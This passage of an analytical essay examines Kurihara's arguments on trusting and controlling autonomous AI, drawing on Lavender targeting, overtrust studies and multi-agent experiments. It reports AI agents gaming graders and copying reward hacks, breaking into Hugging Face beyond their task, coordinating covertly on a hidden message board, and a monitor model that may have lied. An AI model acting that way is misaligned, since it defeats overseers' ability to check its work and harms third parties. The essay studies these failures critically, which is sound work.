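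The main public source on Lavender is an investigation by the reporter Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. It supports much of this account, but it indicates that checking declined because commanders decided to reduce it, not because it simply faded away. According to the investigation's text, which iSideWith reproduces, Lavender began as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred targets and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved automatic use of its lists. Ynetnews reports the same sequence.

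They were also in a hurry. Before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, an Arab News article that draws on the Guardian's interviews. Once the war began, officers faced constant demands for more targets. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, only long enough to confirm that it was a man, according to a passage published by Longreads (2024). That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas. At its peak the system listed 37,000 people. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked.

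Misidentification was only part of the danger to civilians. According to Nordot, the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking militant and as many as 100 for a commander, limits that a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed. The Israeli military rejects the investigation's account, saying that Lavender is simply a database and that analysts must examine the targets, The Conversation reports.

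If the officers' account is right, the army followed roughly the path Kurihara recommends. It tried the system, liked the results and delegated more. But the 90% measured only whether a person was linked to Hamas, which is little evidence that an attack was justified. And the people who judged the trial a success were not the ones who would be harmed by the system's errors. Kurihara presents the story as one of gradual dependence, which calls for vigilance, but a deliberate decision to stop checking calls for rules about who may make it and who answers for the consequences.

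### Warranted trust or habit?

Engineers who study how people work with machines have long known that a machine's successes can lead people to trust it too much. In *信頼・不信・過信* ("Trust, Distrust and Overtrust"), Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018) describes a user who at first doubts a clever machine and is then impressed by it. After enough successes, the user may come to expect the machine to handle whatever happens. Past successes don't justify that expectation, because it includes situations in which the machine has never been used.

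Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people's reliance on an AI changes as they use it. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, the researchers told an AI adviser to argue for a particular answer, which was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI that was right 67% of the time and the one that was wrong 21% of the time. When they did not learn the correct answer, the AI that was wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was right.

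A good record can build warranted trust, but only if people can find out whether the advice was good. Participants tended to rely heavily on the AI from the beginning and to pull back only when they saw it fail, whereas Kurihara expects trust to start low and grow.

One result bears directly on his plan to move from easy problems to hard ones. In the first experiment, the researchers ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. For 24 people, an assistant that had been right four times in a row now argued for a false answer, and it persuaded them 96% of the time. Those participants had received feedback throughout. Their trust in the assistant was reasonable on the evidence they had, but it did not protect them when the assistant changed.

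The experiments also weaken the case for relying on an AI's explanations as a safeguard. Conversations in which the AI gave reasons persuaded people far more than a bare statement of its answer, but true answers had an advantage over false ones only when participants were already very confident. The participants in the first two experiments were psychology students, and the AI, unlike an ordinary assistant, had instructions to persuade them even of falsehoods. Still, few voters can be confident about decisions on war and climate, where feedback is slow or never comes. A climate policy may take decades to show its effect, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. People who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, which supports Kurihara's later worries about people losing the habit of thinking hard.

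Something similar may be happening at work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell. The researchers think habit is a more likely explanation than improvement in the agents' code, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

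People can check an AI less often and still oversee it. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Watching for trouble and stepping in may be better oversight than clicking "approve" a hundred times a day. This would work for a coding agent but not for a hidden Buddha, because the person has to be able to see what the AI is doing.

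People might lose control of society even if each AI they rely on has earned their trust. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to care what people want. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Each step could look sensible, and each success would increase the pressure to take the next, so this could happen without a hostile AI or a seizure of power.

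Kurihara's defence of willing acceptance does not answer this, because people could willingly accept every step. Competition also makes their acceptance less willing than it sounds. In his 2025 slides, he observes that people will have to use AI because others do. He argues that in war, opponents will let AI make split-second decisions, so the side that waits for slower and more error-prone humans will lose. He concludes that people will end up leaving the trigger to AI, though he insists that it must explain itself to them. If it explains itself only after firing, people have no chance to refuse.

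*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, people might keep enough of their roles to retain their influence. Kurihara can't rely much on this objection, because his own plan depends on AI improving until it can solve problems that people cannot.

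## Does he show that autonomous AI can be kept under control?

An AI that solves problems people cannot solve would be hard for people to supervise. In his 2021 paper, Kurihara accepts that autonomous machines will be harder to control than tools and insists that an AI must never rewrite its own goal.

### A goal nobody can change

The ban matters because people set only the top goal in his scheme. If the AI could change that goal, nothing its designers decided would still constrain it.

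A fixed goal doesn't make the subgoals safe, though. An AI with the goal of keeping a house clean could throw away a child's half-built model railway or shut the dog outside for good, without any change to its goal. The abstract goals that Kurihara favours can be reached in more bad ways than specific ones. The designers may also have chosen the wrong goal. People would then need to change it, and the AI would have a reason to stop them, because a corrected AI would no longer pursue the old goal.

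Kurihara does not explain how to enforce the ban. In his 2025 slides, he lists unchangeable goals as a technical concern and asks where an AI that learns in order to win will end up. These problems are connected because he wants autonomous AI to acquire new behaviours, and a system that keeps learning may come to pursue a different goal in practice even if nobody has changed its written goal.

Kurihara puts some hope in the first design. In the 2024 paper, he writes that AI has no natural lifespan and can evolve far faster than living things, but that humans will design the first version and so influence how later ones develop. He rightly takes this as a reason for caution, but influence falls well short of control, and later versions could inherit the first one's flaws as easily as its virtues.

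The 2017 ethics guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence have nine articles. The first eight cover duties such as contributing to humanity, obeying the law and respecting privacy, and Article 9 extends these duties to AI itself. Kurihara sat on the panel when the society debated the guidelines in public that May, according to the society's account (2017). In his 2024 talk, he argued that an AI that complied with the first eight articles would have to be autonomous. That seems right, since a simple machine such as a washing machine can't act with integrity. But an autonomous AI could also act without integrity, and Article 9 provides no way to prevent that.

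He names only one method of control, which is to have AI monitor AI. He calls this "an eye for an eye" and regrets that it will leave people less and less room to step in. They would have to rely on the monitor, which might share the faults of the AI it watches.

### A crash without a culprit

Kurihara's best argument about control is about groups, and it needs no autonomous AI at all. In a flash crash, share prices plunge within moments. He explains how simple trading programs could cause one:

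1. Almost every program has a rule to sell heavily if prices fall past a certain level in a short time.
2. A few programs also have a rule to sell heavily when words such as "disaster" or "terrorism" suddenly become common on Twitter.
3. A burst of such posts appears, and those few programs sell.
4. Some other programs react to the falling price by selling too, which pushes it down sharply.
5. Most of the remaining programs then sell at almost the same moment, and the price collapses.

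Every program did what its maker intended. In theory, the makers could add rules for handling a crash. But Kurihara says they would first have to predict how all the programs would behave together, which is extremely difficult, and firms keep their algorithms secret. He warns that the same thing could happen with weapons, even if each one had a perfect program and a person pulled the trigger.

Stock exchanges limit such crashes by halting trading when prices fall too fast, which they can do without changing the programs' rules or even knowing them.

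### Steering an ant trail

In 2024 Kurihara proposed the opposite approach, changing the members of the group. He was discussing artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means an intelligence that humans could not understand. He holds that AI trained on human data cannot essentially surpass humans. Even if it made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, humans could still understand it, though perhaps only geniuses could.

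However, an AI could exceed human ability while remaining within human comprehension. People can often follow a proof they could not have found, so an AI could surpass every mathematician at discovery while all its results remained understandable. A proof also does not change while people study it, unlike an AI that is acting in the world.

Kurihara thinks ASI would have to emerge, because humans could not create it directly. It might arise from a huge number of autonomous AIs, much as thought arises from neurons that cannot recognise what the brain is doing. He adds that ASI may never emerge, given how many AIs and resources it would take. If it did, people would experience its effects as they would a natural phenomenon.

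He bases his proposal for control on ants. Each ant follows a simple rule about pheromones, the scents that ants leave for one another, and together the ants produce the shortest path to food. Putting an obstacle on the trail has little effect because the ants form a new path around it, but changing the rule that each ant follows changes the trail. In the same way, he suggests, modifying the rules of each autonomous AI "may change the behavior of emerging ASI". On his closing slide, he drops the "may" and writes that "emergence can be controlled".

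Changing a trail is much easier than controlling an ASI. A scientist can watch the whole trail and try a different rule if the result is poor. If an ASI's thinking were beyond human understanding, nobody could judge the result this way, and a bad result might leave no chance to try again. The remedy also depends on the kind of prediction that Kurihara called extremely difficult for trading programs, and rival companies would all have to change their AIs.

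Some groups of AI may be more predictable than he feared. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied language models playing a simple coordination game. Interaction could amplify the models' individual biases, create new ones or override the models' preferences. The effect of group size was not linear, so a test on a small group could mislead about larger ones. But above a critical size, the simulations matched the predictions of a mathematical model. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that one type of curve described how agents followed the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. Larger groups were probably at least as prone to going wrong together. But real agents can do far more than choose between two opinions.

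### The message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there by writing them as folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store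 to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had got it. They therefore looked for a way to fool the grader, and some hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how it worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and others later got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

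None of this required an agent to rewrite its goal. The goal of passing the exercise led agents to try to fool the grader, then to seek information about it, and then to Hugging Face. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Kurihara's ban doesn't cover this, since an AI can work toward someone else's goal without changing its own. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

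The case also shows that Article 9 achieves little if an AI can recognise a rule and break it anyway. One agent did call the activity malicious and refuse to take part, according to the LessWrong version of the investigation, but the attack went on without it.

Kurihara was right about obstacles. On 6 July, after a security problem, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased an earlier message board. Two days later the agents had a new one. But unlike the ants, the agents knew they were a group and could make plans for the group. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" Another became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

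METR's investigation was also a trial of AI monitoring AI. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. As a reader, GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. People could have understood the transcripts but would not have had time to read them all.

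Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this.

### What one cheat can do

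Controlled experiments separate the influence of the group from these other causes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete.

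When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

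A monitor can catch almost every cheat and still fail to stop cheating from spreading through a group of agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

The experiments reveal a gap in the ant comparison. Changing an ant's rule necessarily changes what the ant does, because the rule describes its behavior, whereas an instruction to an AI describes only what somebody wants it to do. Vaid's agents had the same instruction whether they worked alone or with others, but they behaved very differently. To apply Kurihara's remedy, developers would have to change how agents actually behave around other agents.

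That may be possible. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This is the best evidence for Kurihara's remedy, because a group of such agents would presumably not have spread the cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did, so an agent that doesn't copy other agents' cheats in one setting may still do so in another.

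Small changes to the rules can also backfire. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that weren't told this and had nothing yet in the record, 4 of 68 did. A manager could easily tell agents the same thing without expecting it to encourage cheating.

Other measures changed what the agents saw. In the networks, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% if they posted warnings. In a smaller experiment with one visible cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that work pass hidden tests before it is labelled "accepted", which is more like a trading halt than a new rule for each agent.

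All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The broader difficulty doesn't depend on those percentages. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can resist correction even when each agent accepts it. Developers who followed Kurihara's advice would therefore have to test the group as well as its members.

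### The price of strictness

Kurihara doubts that people would keep such controls even if they worked. In his 2025 slides for an audience concerned with security, he argues that strict control makes an AI less adaptable, and that the more adaptable side has the advantage in the field. If results are all that matter, he concludes, people will have no choice but to delegate everything to AI.

This is a serious problem for his remedy, because limits on how AIs coordinate would be a form of strict control. METR found that the agents on the message board achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone. A company that stopped its agents from cooperating so freely would lose some of that ability, and a less careful competitor would keep it. In ordinary business the pressure is weaker, since few customers want an agent that might attack another company. In war, an army might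 accept the risk if it feared defeat more. Kurihara identifies this pressure but offers no way to resist it.

### Equal terms

Hiroshi Yamakawa, another Japanese AI researcher, doubts that humans can control advanced AI unilaterally. In *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), he argues that guardrails and alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue what people intend, may become less effective as AI grows more general and autonomous. He wants humans and AIs to live together "on equal terms", and in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* he rejects the "master-servant framework". Kurihara, by contrast, leaves the AI's goal to a human designer, even for his hidden Buddha.

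According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he set out a plan in July 2025 in which AIs would develop their own ethics that favour humanity, and an "immune system" of AIs would restrain rogue ones. Humans and AIs would sign a joint defence treaty, and human groups that AIs trusted would help lead a gradual change to government by AI. The immune system is a larger version of Kurihara's AI monitors. Vaid's warnings suggest that the immune system could help if enough of its members were honest and spoke up early.

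One reader of the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment or control, since otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. The objection is strong, because a much more powerful party keeps an agreement only as long as it wants to. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more work on alignment and could help if a superintelligence turned out to be only partly aligned. That is sensible as a fallback. But when somebody asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AIs, he suggested that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy of biological societies. AIs could study those without treating humans as equals.

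On 10 June 2025, before the public call for signatures, the announcement listed nine early signatories. Kurihara was not among them, and his 2025 slides do not mention the manifesto. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on shogi (Japanese chess), did sign. At the July event, Matsubara argued that symbiosis is possible even if AI remains a tool. He gave the example of the champion Sota Fujii, who improves by training with shogi software. If Matsubara is right, people can have some of the symbiosis Kurihara wants without AI that is harder to control.
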